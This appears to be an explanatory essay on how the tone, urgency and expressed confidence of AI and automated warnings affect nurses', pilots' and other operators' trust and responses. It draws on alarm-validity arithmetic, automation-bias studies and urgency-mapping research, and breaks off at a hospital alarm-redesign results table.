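# How an AI Assistant's Tone and Expressed Confidence Affect Operators' Trust in High-Stakes Warnings

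## How warnings work and how operators come to over-trust them

An alarm system monitors a process, such as a patient's breathing or the coolant flow in a reactor, and signals when a reading leaves its normal range. The operator, who might be a nurse, a pilot, a control-room engineer or an emergency dispatcher, receives the signal and decides what to do. For decades the signal was a tone, a light or a few recorded words. Now a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can put the alarm into ordinary sentences. These can sound certain or doubtful, friendly or curt, which may affect whether an operator follows a wrong warning, ignores a true one or stops checking.

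Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm about the patient in bed 12 during a night shift, and the hospital's assistant sends the nurse a message: "Hi Dana! The monitor has picked up early deterioration in bed 12, so he needs you at the bedside now." The only facts in the message are that an alarm has gone off and that it concerns bed 12. The rest is delivery, meaning how a warning is expressed apart from the facts it reports. Here that includes the greeting, the casual "so" and the absence of any doubt. Dana has other patients waiting, and the message doesn't include how often such alarms turn out to be true.

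Most parts of this scene already exist in hospitals. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report from the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse's shift based on the experiences of real nurses. An alert from a "virtual nurse" calls her away from one room to a patient at risk of falling in another, and later she checks AI summaries of a patient's chart for errors. Such alerts can be worth heeding. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a hospital study of an alert system that called the rapid response team automatically. The study linked the system to more call-outs and fewer inpatient deaths, but this link cannot prove that the alerts saved the patients.

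AI assistants are also coming to control rooms. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a reactor research rig in which OpenAI's GPT-4o model received sensor values as text and wrote guidance for the operator. The model warned of readings that made no physical sense, such as a negative flow rate, and recommended control changes in steps of 5% with 30-second holds.

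### The four outcomes of an alarm

An alarm has four possible outcomes, depending on whether there is a danger and whether the alarm sounds. If there is a danger, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no danger, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence (known in the research literature as a "correct rejection").

No sensor separates danger from safety perfectly, so designers have to choose the reading at which the alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested student pilots with an imperfect alert for nearby aircraft. Of 80 aircraft, 46 were on course to come too close. With a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of the 46 and sounded falsely for 10 of the other 34. With a lower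 threshold, it caught 42 and sounded falsely for 16.

Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. That assumption seems hard to dispute on a hospital ward, where a miss may mean a death and a false alarm means a walk down the corridor. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, but outside the laboratory the event is usually rare, so a much larger share of the warnings from a low threshold are likely to be false.

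Suppose a monitor makes 100,000 checks, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real event. Also suppose the monitor catches 99% of events and gives a false alarm on 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

| | Real event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 hits | 4,995 false alarms |
| Alarm silent | 1 miss | 94,905 correct silences |

Alarm validity, which statisticians call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true:

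validity = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 99 ÷ 5,094 ≈ 1.9%

So a monitor that catches nearly everything still gives alarms that are wrong about 98 times in 100, because real events are so rare. If one check in ten coincided with a real event, 69% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. To reach even 50% at the original rarity, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 5% of uneventful checks to about 0.1%.

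Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, likewise point out that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false alarms. In their review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) say that designers often fail to account for this rarity when they balance false alarms against misses, and they name false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. Operators who encounter many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

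If the monitor behind Dana's message works like the one in the table, the confident statement about bed 12 has roughly a one-in-fifty chance of being right.

### Compliance and reliance

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, treat whether to answer an alarm as a decision under uncertainty. An operator who knew the alarm's validity (p, the probability that it is true) and the harm from each kind of mistake could work out what to do. For a nurse, going to the bedside is the better choice when p times the harm of neglecting a real event is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of a needless trip. With p at 1.9%, neglect has to be about fifty times as harmful as a needless trip. It is far more harmful than that when the patient may be dying and the trip takes two minutes, so answering an alarm that is nearly always false can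 be rational.

Instead of immediately obeying or ignoring an alarm, operators can often check other information first. Checking takes time away from other work, so Manzey and colleagues expect operators to skip it when an alarm seems either very likely or very unlikely to be true. Wording that makes a doubtful alarm seem certain could therefore lead operators to skip the check.

An operator has to decide what to do while an alarm is silent as well as when it sounds. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting as if the danger is real when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. The distinction goes back to an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), whose results hinted that people's trust in a warning system has these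 two dimensions.

In principle, compliance should depend on alarm validity, the share of alarms that are true, and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct. In the table, these shares are 1.9% and 99.999%, so operators should trust the monitor very little when it sounds and almost completely when it is silent.

A traditional alarm stays silent when it detects no problem, but an assistant can tell the operator that there are no alarms, for example by saying "All quiet on the ward tonight, nothing to worry about." This message affects reliance, whereas the message about bed 12 affects compliance. A cheerful tone could therefore do harm in two ways, by leading an operator to respond to a false alarm or by keeping her from checking on a patient whose problem the monitor has missed.

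In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, much as a luggage screener searches for a knife. In the cued trials, either a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue appeared before each grid. The green cue resembles a spoken "all clear" because it explicitly signaled that there was no threat. To measure compliance and reliance, the experimenters compared how readily each student reported a threat with and without a cue.

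Changing how often the green cue was right, from 75% to 95%, did not affect responses to the red cue. But the red cue's accuracy did affect responses to the green one. When the red cue was right 75% of the time, students ignored the green cue, even though it was right 90% of the time. They did use it when the red cue was right 95% of the time. False alarms had made students distrust the system's reassurances as well as its warnings. The groups were small, at fifteen students each, and half of all grids contained a target. The cues were colours, so the experiment did not test tone. It does suggest that an operator's response to an assistant's "all clear" will depend partly on whether its earlier alarms were right.

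Research on chat assistants uses the word "reliance" differently. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines "overreliance" as accepting a system's output when it is wrong or handing over a decision inappropriately. "Acceptance" is a better term for following an assistant's advice, right or wrong, because a person can often follow advice and still check for problems when no alarm sounds.

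### Automation bias

Operators often don't check a warning against the other evidence they can see. If they did, low validity would do little damage. Automation bias means following an automated cue, or treating the absence of one as reassurance, instead of checking other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission.

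A commission error is acting on a wrong cue. In the classic demonstration, Mosier and colleagues staged an engine fire in a flight simulator in 1992, and an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots followed this advice even though their instruments contradicted it, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

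An omission error is failing to act because no cue came. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Language models can cause omission errors in a new way, because a summary can leave out an alarm that the monitor raised. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes the model's attention and the operator's as two gates in series. It predicts that, because of automation bias, a clinician working alone will not recover a finding that the model leaves out. This prediction comes from older research on automation, and the evidence for it is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the findings of both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks come from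 systems without AI. It also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

One explanation for automation bias is that following an automated cue saves effort for an operator with several jobs. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that complacency about automation appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The other explanation is that operators trust the machine too much and believe it knows better than they do. Jovchevski and colleagues use these explanations to distinguish two forms of the bias.

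Weak automation bias means acting on the cue, or on its absence, without checking available contrary evidence. Dana would show it if she called the response team from the corridor without looking at the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. In simpler cases, wrong advice from the software raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no software. One reason given for the commission errors was that students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

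Strong automation bias means following the cue despite knowing of evidence against it. Dana would show it if she found the patient pink, awake and chatting, but still called the team because the message said he was deteriorating. Researchers measure this bias by counting how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, says this measure isolates the bias from other errors of thought. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own view for the AI's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and spoiled a correct one 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors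 larger.

The experiment did not control for how sure the experts were of their own estimates, and an expert who is unsure may be quite reasonable to defer to a system that has served her well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, however confident the person is in her own judgement. They also point to a game in which players first judged whether a partner would cooperate. Among players who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated themselves, compared with 44% when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged cooperation. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

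The reply holds by definition, and the game shows that a label alone can outweigh a person's own assessment. The pathology result is less decisive, because the experts made 29 good switches and 38 bad ones, which is not far from breaking even. It is also hard to tell from these totals which experts should have known better.

The distinction still matters for the wording of warnings because the two forms call for different remedies. A message that ends with "check his breathing first" might help an operator who would otherwise not look, but it does little for one who has looked and believes the message anyway. Not every uncritical response counts as bias. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases where workload or design puts the contrary evidence out of practical reach, such as when understaffing leaves a nurse no time to look.

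### Trust that matches the system

Telling operators to trust machines less would not solve the problem. In the digit-search experiment, students would have scored better in every condition by obeying the cues. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they argue that it should match what the system can do. Too much trust, or overtrust, leads to misuse, such as the crew's failure to take over on the *Royal Majesty*. Too little, or distrust, leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

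Lee and See's second requirement is resolution, meaning that trust should rise and fall with the system's capability. An operator who gives every alarm the same middling trust has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is correct on average. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, so that operators judge each function separately rather than the machine as a whole. Dana would then trust the monitor's silence almost completely, its alarms hardly at all, and the assistant's explanations as far as their past accuracy justifies.

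*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% against 92%). A feature that people take as a sign of quality thus went with more acceptance of both good and bad answers, which is an example of poor resolution. Because the physicians themselves judged which citations gave support, the comparison cannot show that citations alone caused the change. The study also concerns medical questions, not alarms.

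An assistant's manner may affect trust in the same way. Lee and See review evidence that people respond socially to computers. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to users with dominant personalities, while software that used phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive users. Neither phrase indicates whether the advice is good.

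### The parts of delivery

"Tone" is too vague a term for an experiment, because a warning can vary in several ways at once. Dana's message could change in each of the following ways while the underlying alarm stayed the same.

Perceived urgency is how quickly a listener feels they must act on a warning. The word "now" and an exclamation mark both raise it. Urgency differs from severity, which is how bad the event would be if the warning is true. A slow leak can be severe without needing an immediate response.

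Expressed confidence is how sure the assistant sounds or says it is, in numbers, words or voice. A hedge is a word that weakens a claim, such as "may" in "He may be deteriorating". It doesn't make the warning less urgent if the sentence still ends in "now". A single word can change how readily people accept advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose vehicles for missions with help from an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. When a label called the adviser "somewhat" rather than "highly" confident, students accepted less of its correct advice and rejected more of its wrong advice. Overall, students who saw the labels did no better than students who did not.

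Fluency is how smoothly the message reads, and length is how much text it contains. A tidy paragraph about bed 12 may seem better founded than a four-word message, even if both come from the same reading. Warmth is friendliness, empathy or cheerfulness, such as the greeting and the use of Dana's name. A message can be warm or cold regardless of how certain it sounds.

Designers choose a fixed alarm's wording in advance. In one version of Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit display, a synthesised voice always said "conflict conflict" for a predicted conflict and "traffic traffic" for a borderline case. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators form a rough idea of an alarm's validity from experience. A phrase that never changes makes it easier to learn how often that warning is right. A language model, however, writes each warning anew, so its wording can vary even when the data don't. The same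 reading might produce "he needs you now" at two o'clock and "it may be worth a look" at four. An operator would naturally take the new wording to mean that something had changed.

Unlike an alarm tone, a model's warning can include the reading that set off the alarm, how often such alarms have been true on this ward, and what to check. It can also include a probability, but that helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

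Researchers and designers disagree about how warnings should be delivered. Some think a warning should sound as urgent as the danger it reports, so that operators respond fastest to the worst events. Others think it should stay calm, because startled operators think and act less well. A third group thinks a warning should include how likely it is to be true, so that operators can decide which alarms to act on and which to check. A fourth group thinks delivery matters little and that operators respond mainly to how often past alarms were false.

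## The view that a warning should sound as urgent as the danger

This view grew out of work on alarms that were too loud. In the early 1980s the psychologist Roy Patterson studied the warning sounds on airliner flight decks. Patterson (1982) reported in *Guidelines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft* that they alerted crews reliably but were unpopular because they flooded the flight deck with strident noise. In *Auditory warning sounds in the work environment* (Patterson, 1990), he called this the "better safe than sorry" approach and objected that it startles people and stops them talking to each other when they most need to.

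Even with the volume turned down, an operator who hears three equally insistent alarms at once can't tell which to deal with first. Pilots worry that cockpit warnings "lack a sense of priority", according to Burt, Bartolome and colleagues (1995), in *A psychophysiological evaluation of the perceived urgency of auditory warning signals*. Judy Edworthy and Elizabeth Hellier, two psychologists in Plymouth who built on Patterson's designs, wanted warnings to sound more urgent the more pressing the situation was. This is called urgency mapping, and Hellier and Edworthy (1999) described it as a well-established aim of warning design in *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*.

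### Ranking alarms by ear

Suppose three alarms reach Dana within a few seconds. The patient in bed 12 has stopped breathing, the drip in bed 4 is nearly empty, and a sensor has slipped off a finger in bed 9. If they all sound equally urgent, she has to recognise each one, remember what it means and work out which order to respond in.

Nurses often cannot identify the alarms they hear. *Re-Sounding Alarms* (Foley, Anderson and Schutz, 2020) cites one study in which only 2 of 14 nurses could identify every alarm in a standard set, and another in which nurses identified 39% of alarms correctly. Many hospital devices follow an international standard whose short melodies share a rhythm and a starting note, which makes them easy to confuse. One American hospital counted more than 350 alarms per patient per day.

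An urgent sound could help Dana even if she had forgotten its meaning, because people seem to recognize urgency in a sound without being taught. Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, point out that everyday sounds get louder, higher and faster as a situation becomes more pressing. People's voices do the same when they are agitated.

Urgency mapping would make many warnings milder, since most alarms on a ward are closer in urgency to an empty drip than to stopped breathing. But it also requires that operators can hear the important alarms. Foley and colleagues note that the hospital standard already has two levels of urgency, yet studies of operating rooms and intensive care units found that other alarms, and even the telephone, could drown out an urgent one.

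It is also somewhat unclear what the sound should match. Hellier and Edworthy use the term "situational urgency", which combines severity with how soon somebody has to act. When the two differ, as in a severe but slow leak, a designer would have to choose which one to match.

### Measuring how urgent a sound seems

In Patterson's method, designers start with a pulse of sound lasting between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. They repeat it at various pitches and spacings to make a burst of one or two seconds, and leave silences between bursts so that people can talk. They can make the warning seem more or less urgent by changing the spacing or pitch, without changing the volume.

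Hellier and Edworthy used magnitude estimation to measure how much changes in a sound affect its perceived urgency. In their 1989 study, twelve psychology students rated bursts of sound from 0, for the least urgent sound they could imagine, to 100, for the most urgent. They were told to give a sound that seemed twice as urgent twice the number. Separate experiments varied the number of repetitions, the speed of the pulses or the total length of the bursts. The students also ranked the sounds, and their rankings agreed closely with their numbers.

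The researchers then fitted the ratings to Stevens's power law, a formula that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1957 for the relation between a physical quantity and the sensation it produces:

perceived urgency = k × (parameter)^m

The parameter is whatever the designer changes, such as the number of pulses per second. The constant k depends on the rating scale. The exponent m shows how strongly the parameter affects perceived urgency. Doubling the parameter doubles the perceived urgency if m is 1 and has a smaller effect if m is below 1. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope m. In all three experiments, a straight line accounted for at least 99% of the variation in the average ratings.

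To double a warning's perceived urgency, a designer has to multiply the sound parameter by 2^(1/m), where m is the exponent relating that parameter to perceived urgency. Hellier and Edworthy found an exponent of 0.61 for speed, so the pulses must come 2^(1/0.61) ≈ 3.1 times as fast. A sound with one pulse a second would need one about every third of a second to seem twice as urgent.

| Parameter | Exponent | Increase that doubles perceived urgency |
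|---|---|---|
| Repetitions (1989) | 0.69 | 2.7 times |
| Speed (1989) | 0.61 | 3.1 times |
| Length (1989) | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| Speed (1999) | 1.35 | 1.7 times |
| Pitch (1999) | 0.37 | 6.5 times |

The last two exponents come from Hellier and Edworthy's 1999 paper, as Russo and Jones (2007) report them in *Urgency is a non-monotonic function of pulse rate*. The two figures for speed differ widely, possibly because the 1989 scale's ceiling of 100 compressed the highest ratings. Hellier compared several methods in her 1991 thesis, *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, and recommended either letting listeners choose their own range of numbers or having them match urgency to another sensation.

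Urgency mapping mainly requires putting sounds in the right order of urgency, and exponents have predicted that order well. In *Improving auditory warning design*, Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) used exponents to calculate equal steps of urgency for three parameters, combined the steps in a new set of sounds and predicted how listeners would rank them. The predicted and actual orders were highly correlated. Designers probably shouldn't rely on the exponents to predict exactly how much more urgent one sound will seem than another.

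The law breaks down at some pulse rates. Russo and Jones played thirty people pulses of noise at rates from about 3 to 200 a second. Perceived urgency rose up to about 18 pulses a second, then fell, then rose again. Above roughly 35 a second, people heard a single tone instead of a rhythm. Each range had its own exponent.

Experience with an alarm can also outweigh its acoustics. *Perception of urgency and alarm design* (2002) describes two experiments in which the acoustic rules held for artificial alarms but not for real ones, probably because people who know an alarm respond to what it has meant in the past. If so, the intended differences in urgency between new alarm sounds could weaken after a few months on a ward.

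### Urgency in a spoken warning

A voice assistant can adjust both its words and how it speaks them. Researchers have studied the two separately, mostly using signal words, which are single words such as "danger" or "caution" that introduce a warning and show its level.

In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues (2000) had people rate the urgency of signal words spoken in an urgent, a non-urgent and a monotone style. Style significantly affected the ratings. The team measured the recordings and found that the urgency came from changes in only a few acoustic features. They built those changes into synthetic speech, and a second experiment found the differences in urgency they had predicted, so a machine can sound urgent without copying a human speaker each time. In *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings* (Hellier, Weedon and colleagues, 2000), the same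 group applied the power law to computer-generated versions of "deadly", "danger", "warning", "caution" and "note" at different speeds.

The word matters as well as the voice. In *Acoustic, semantic and phonetic influences in spoken warning signal words* (Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues, 2003), listeners gave "deadly" and "danger" higher ratings than "attention" and "don't". The speakers' delivery could have caused the difference, so the researchers repeated the test with synthetic voices whose acoustics they controlled, and the effect of the word remained. In a further test, the signal words scored significantly higher than neutral words that sounded similar, which suggests that much of their urgency comes from their meaning.

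Speech rate strongly affects how urgent a synthetic voice sounds. Park and Jang (1999), in *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency*, played a fictitious car warning to ten native English speakers and ten Koreans who had studied English for over ten years. The exponent relating speech rate to perceived urgency was 1.687, so a voice had to speak only about 1.5 times as fast to seem twice as urgent. Raising the pitch also made the warning seem more urgent, but for native speakers the pitch had to be 2.2 times as high to double the perceived urgency.

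Real emergency announcements gave a different result. Kobayashi, Hamada and Akagi (2022), in *Acoustic features correlated to perceived urgency in evacuation announcements*, used five recordings, varying in urgency, of one Japanese television announcer telling viewers to "get away now" during a 2016 tsunami alert. They swapped one feature at a time between the recordings, and ten listeners rated how urgent the results sounded. A calm recording given the pitch of an urgent one sounded about as urgent as the recording that supplied the pitch. Swapping the timing had much less effect.

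These findings may not conflict. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese listeners may be especially sensitive to pitch because Japanese uses it to tell words apart. They also note that people find it hard to speak clearly at 1.5 times the normal rate, which is the increase that doubled urgency in Park and Jang's experiment. The announcer's speed varied little, so it had less chance to matter. Software can speak faster than an announcer, but a warning is of little use if operators can't follow it.

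The largest of these speech studies tested take-over requests, which are messages telling the driver of a partly automated car to take the wheel. *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving* (Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2017) reports ratings from 2,669 people in 95 countries, who each heard 10 of 140 recordings. Faster speech again sounded more urgent. Listeners rated "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" as the most urgent phrases and "Could you please take over?" as the least urgent.

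The more urgent phrases tended to be less pleasant (a correlation of −0.72 across 14 phrases), and Bazilinskyy and de Winter warn that people may ignore or switch off a warning system they dislike. The most urgent of their six voices seemed to shout from a distance. Listeners also found it the least pleasant and the hardest to understand, though this may be partly because its volume was low.

### From ratings to actions

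Most of these experiments measured how urgent people said a warning was, which doesn't show that an operator would respond to it correctly. None of the participants in the car study was driving, and the tsunami listeners sat in a soundproof room.

Defenders of urgency mapping can point to studies of response time. Russo and Jones had nine people keep a cursor on a target while pressing a button whenever they heard a sound. People responded faster to sounds with higher urgency ratings (a correlation of −0.84 between rating and response time), with times ranging from about 385 milliseconds for the quickest to 546 for the slowest. *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times* (Suied, Susini and McAdams, 2008) found a much smaller effect. Pulses every 100 milliseconds seemed far more urgent than pulses every 300, but people responded to them only about 10 milliseconds sooner. The benefit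 was somewhat larger when people had a demanding task, and Suied and colleagues expect it to grow under real pressure. Of two earlier experiments they describe, one found faster responses to more urgent sounds and the other, by Burt and colleagues, found no significant difference.

A few hundredths of a second matter to a driver about to hit something, but very little to a nurse who needs twenty seconds to reach the bed. People in these tests also pressed a button at any sound, without having to choose what to do. The tests therefore show that people react faster to urgent sounds, but not whether they make better decisions.

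Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues (2000), in *The Relationship between Task Performance, Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency*, came closer to testing the mapping itself. Participants had to do an addition task when they heard a warning, and the warning's urgency either matched the task's difficulty or didn't. They again responded fastest to the most urgent warnings, and a mismatch made their performance worse in some conditions. This is modest support for the view, because the study matched urgency to the difficulty of a sum rather than to a danger.

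Spoken warnings appear to have larger effects, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which people reacted 1.3 seconds faster to urgent take-over requests than to non-urgent ones. An urgent request was "Danger! Collision imminent; You have control!" and a non-urgent one was "Warning! GPS signal weak; Want to take over?" People would react faster to a collision than to a weak GPS signal however the car phrased the warning, so the 1.3 seconds can't be attributed to delivery alone.

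An urgent voice has some effect of its own. In *Listen Out! Behavioural and Subjective Responses to Verbal Warnings* (Ljungberg, Parmentier and colleagues, 2012), people tried to remember a sequence of items on a screen while occasional one-word warnings interrupted them. An urgent intonation disrupted their memory more than the emotional content of the word did. The disruption affected only the item just after the warning. An urgent voice evidently takes attention away from other work, as an alarm should when the danger is real, but this is a nuisance when the alarm is false.

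The most striking evidence comes from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, when some residents heard the evacuation announcements but stayed where they were. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a 2012 report that the tsunami claimed fewer victims in municipalities where the announcements sounded urgent, and say that calm, polite announcements elsewhere may have hidden the danger. But coastal towns also differ in many other ways, such as the height of the wave and the distance to high ground. In a follow-up with 57 recordings from the 2016 alert, the announcements that made more people think the situation was very dangerous also made more people say they would certainly obey (a correlation of 0.74). However, these people were listening in a laboratory, where it is much easier to say they would obey than it would be to leave home.

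### Urgency and truth

Even if an urgent voice reliably made operators act, it would make them act on false alarms too. Urgency mapping matches the sound to how serious the event would be, without accounting for how likely it is to be happening. With the monitor described earlier, an assistant that used its most urgent voice for every alarm about a patient's breathing would nearly always be wrong. Park and Jang warned of a version of this risk, in which designers alter a synthetic voice merely to make it stand out and listeners may come to treat the needlessly urgent warnings as "crying wolf".

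Defenders can answer that operators are meant to use a warning's urgency to decide what to deal with first, not whether to believe it. This works when competing alarms are about equally likely to be true, but otherwise the order can be wrong. Suppose the alarm for bed 12 has a 2% chance of being true, and missing a real event there would do 100 units of harm. The alarm for bed 4 has a 50% chance of being true, and missing a real event there would do 10 units. The expected harm from ignoring the alarm is 2 units for bed 12 and 5 units for bed 4. The operator should therefore go to bed 4 first, but a voice whose urgency depended only on severity would direct them to bed 12.

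Listeners also probably don't judge a warning's urgency separately from its truth. In a 2003 study by Edworthy and colleagues, ratings of a word's urgency and believability were highly correlated when the speakers were human, and somewhat less so when the voices were synthetic. The study tested single words out of context, so it can't show that an urgent assistant would persuade a nurse that a false alarm was real. But it gives reason to worry that listeners will also take a voice chosen to show severity as a sign of confidence.

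### What is left in a written message

Much of what these researchers learned to control, such as pitch and speaking rate, is absent from a text warning on a phone. The operator also has to look at the screen before the message can have any effect. Park and Jang cite a study of warning labels on consumer products in which people saw and read the warnings but didn't necessarily comply with them.

The effect of word choice seems the most likely to carry over to written warnings, since "danger" outranked "attention" even when the researchers controlled the voice. But participants heard those words rather than reading them. The people who rated the take-over phrases also heard them, read by a synthetic voice, even though some phrases differed only in punctuation, such as "Could you please take over" with and without a question mark. None of these experiments tested the effect of an exclamation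 mark on a screen.

Words alone may also convey a narrower range of urgency than tones do. *Comparing Speech and Nonspeech Warnings* (Edworthy, Walters and colleagues, 2000) tested three tones against the words "deadly", "warning" and "note", each in three versions of different urgency. The tones covered a wider range of urgency than the words, even though the words were spoken and the voice could add urgency. In writing, "deadly" and "note" might differ even less in urgency. If so, a hospital might do better to use a tone to convey urgency and text to give the facts.

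Unlike a tone, text can state the order in which to respond. "Go to bed 12 first, then bed 4; bed 9 can wait" ranks the three alarms without dramatic words. An assistant can write this only if it can see all three alarms and knows which is worst. If it sends a separate message as each alarm arrives, Dana has to compare the wording again, which works only if the assistant keeps "urgent" for alarms like bed 12 and never uses it for an empty drip.

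## The view that a warning should stay calm

On this view, an assistant should give every warning in the same calm tone, however bad the news is. It would report a stopped heart and an empty drip in the same voice, and the operator could tell which was worse only from the words. The argument for this starts from Patterson's complaint that strident flight-deck alarms startled crews and cut off their conversation.

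### What a harsh alarm costs

The features that make a sound urgent also make it unpleasant. In *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues (2025) explain that the brain quickly processes high pitch, abrupt onsets and bright timbre, but that such sounds also activate circuits associated with stress and aversion. In *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues (2026) quote a hospital staff member who was startled by the monitor's tone when a patient's blood oxygen slipped from 100% to 98%, though both readings are healthy. Another said that the alarms sometimes frightened patients who were going under anaesthetic.

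Harsh warnings can also interrupt thought. Ljungberg and colleagues found that an urgent voice disrupted people's memory. A calm voice would probably reduce this disruption without removing it. In *Using Auditory Streaming to Reduce Disruption to Serial Memory*, Banbury, Tremblay and colleagues (2003) studied low-priority spoken warnings that arrived during more important work, and found that speech warnings in general could disrupt memory.

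A harsh sound has these drawbacks for operators at every alarm, true or false. Since most of Dana's alarms are false, it would usually interrupt her for nothing, and even when an alarm was true, it might save her only a fraction of a second.

Another argument is that operators silence a harsh alarm before working out what it means. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. One of the staff quoted by Gasciauskaite and colleagues wanted a simpler way to silence the tone, but that doesn't show that anyone was silencing alarms too early.

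Designers can also give the wrong alarm the most urgent sound. Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) describes a study in which Griffon helicopter pilots said the warnings that sounded most urgent were the least important. An even tone can't mislead a crew this way, because it doesn't indicate which warnings matter most.

### Monotone and urgent voices in the cockpit

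*Effects of Talker Sex and Voice Style of Verbal Cockpit Warnings* (Arrabito, 2009) is the most direct test of a flat voice. A male and a female actor recorded each warning word in a monotone, an urgent voice and a whisper. Participants had to identify the warnings while doing a visual task. The background was quiet in the first experiment, and in the second it was a babble of speech that imitated cockpit radio traffic.

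According to Defence Research and Development Canada, where Arrabito worked, people in the quiet experiment identified monotone and urgent warnings fastest, regardless of the actor. With the babble, people did best when the male actor spoke in either of those two styles. People therefore identified urgent warnings no faster than monotone ones in either experiment, and no more accurately over the babble.

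Arrabito's preliminary experiment, *The Relation of Vocal Emotions and Gender to Convey Urgency* (2001), had pointed the same way. In it, 26 women and 26 men pressed one of six buttons when they heard "bingo", "caution", "climb", "gear", "lock" or "warning", and chose correctly in 97.3% of trials. They responded fastest on average to an emotional voice, but the difference between voice styles was not significant. They responded 45 milliseconds faster to the female voice than to the male one, the opposite of the later result with babble, and Arrabito has cautioned against generalizing about which is better.

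In all these experiments, people were expecting warnings and only had to name them. An urgent voice might matter more to a pilot who is not expecting a warning or has to decide whether to act on it. Kobayashi and colleagues' listeners, after all, found the same evacuation order less urgent when the announcer said it calmly. Still, Arrabito's work shows that people can understand a warning as quickly in a flat voice as in an urgent one.

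### Softer alarms in a Zurich hospital

Philips worked with the design firm Sen Sound to make its patient monitor alarms less harsh. The designers gave low-priority alarms a rounder sound with longer gaps between tones, and gave medium-priority alarms a distinct pitch and timing. They made high-priority alarms less sharp but still attention-grabbing.

Hunn and colleagues tested anaesthesia staff at University Hospital Zurich before the hospital introduced the new sounds, and again after at least four months of use. Seventy-seven nurses and doctors completed both rounds. Each heard nine alarms against operating-room noise, judged each alarm's priority as low, medium or high, and then rated the sounds.

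| | Old sounds | New sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal (out of 4) | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Functionality (out of 4) | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Low-priority alarms recognised | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| Medium-priority alarms recognised | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| High-priority alarms recognised | 81.4% | 89.0% |

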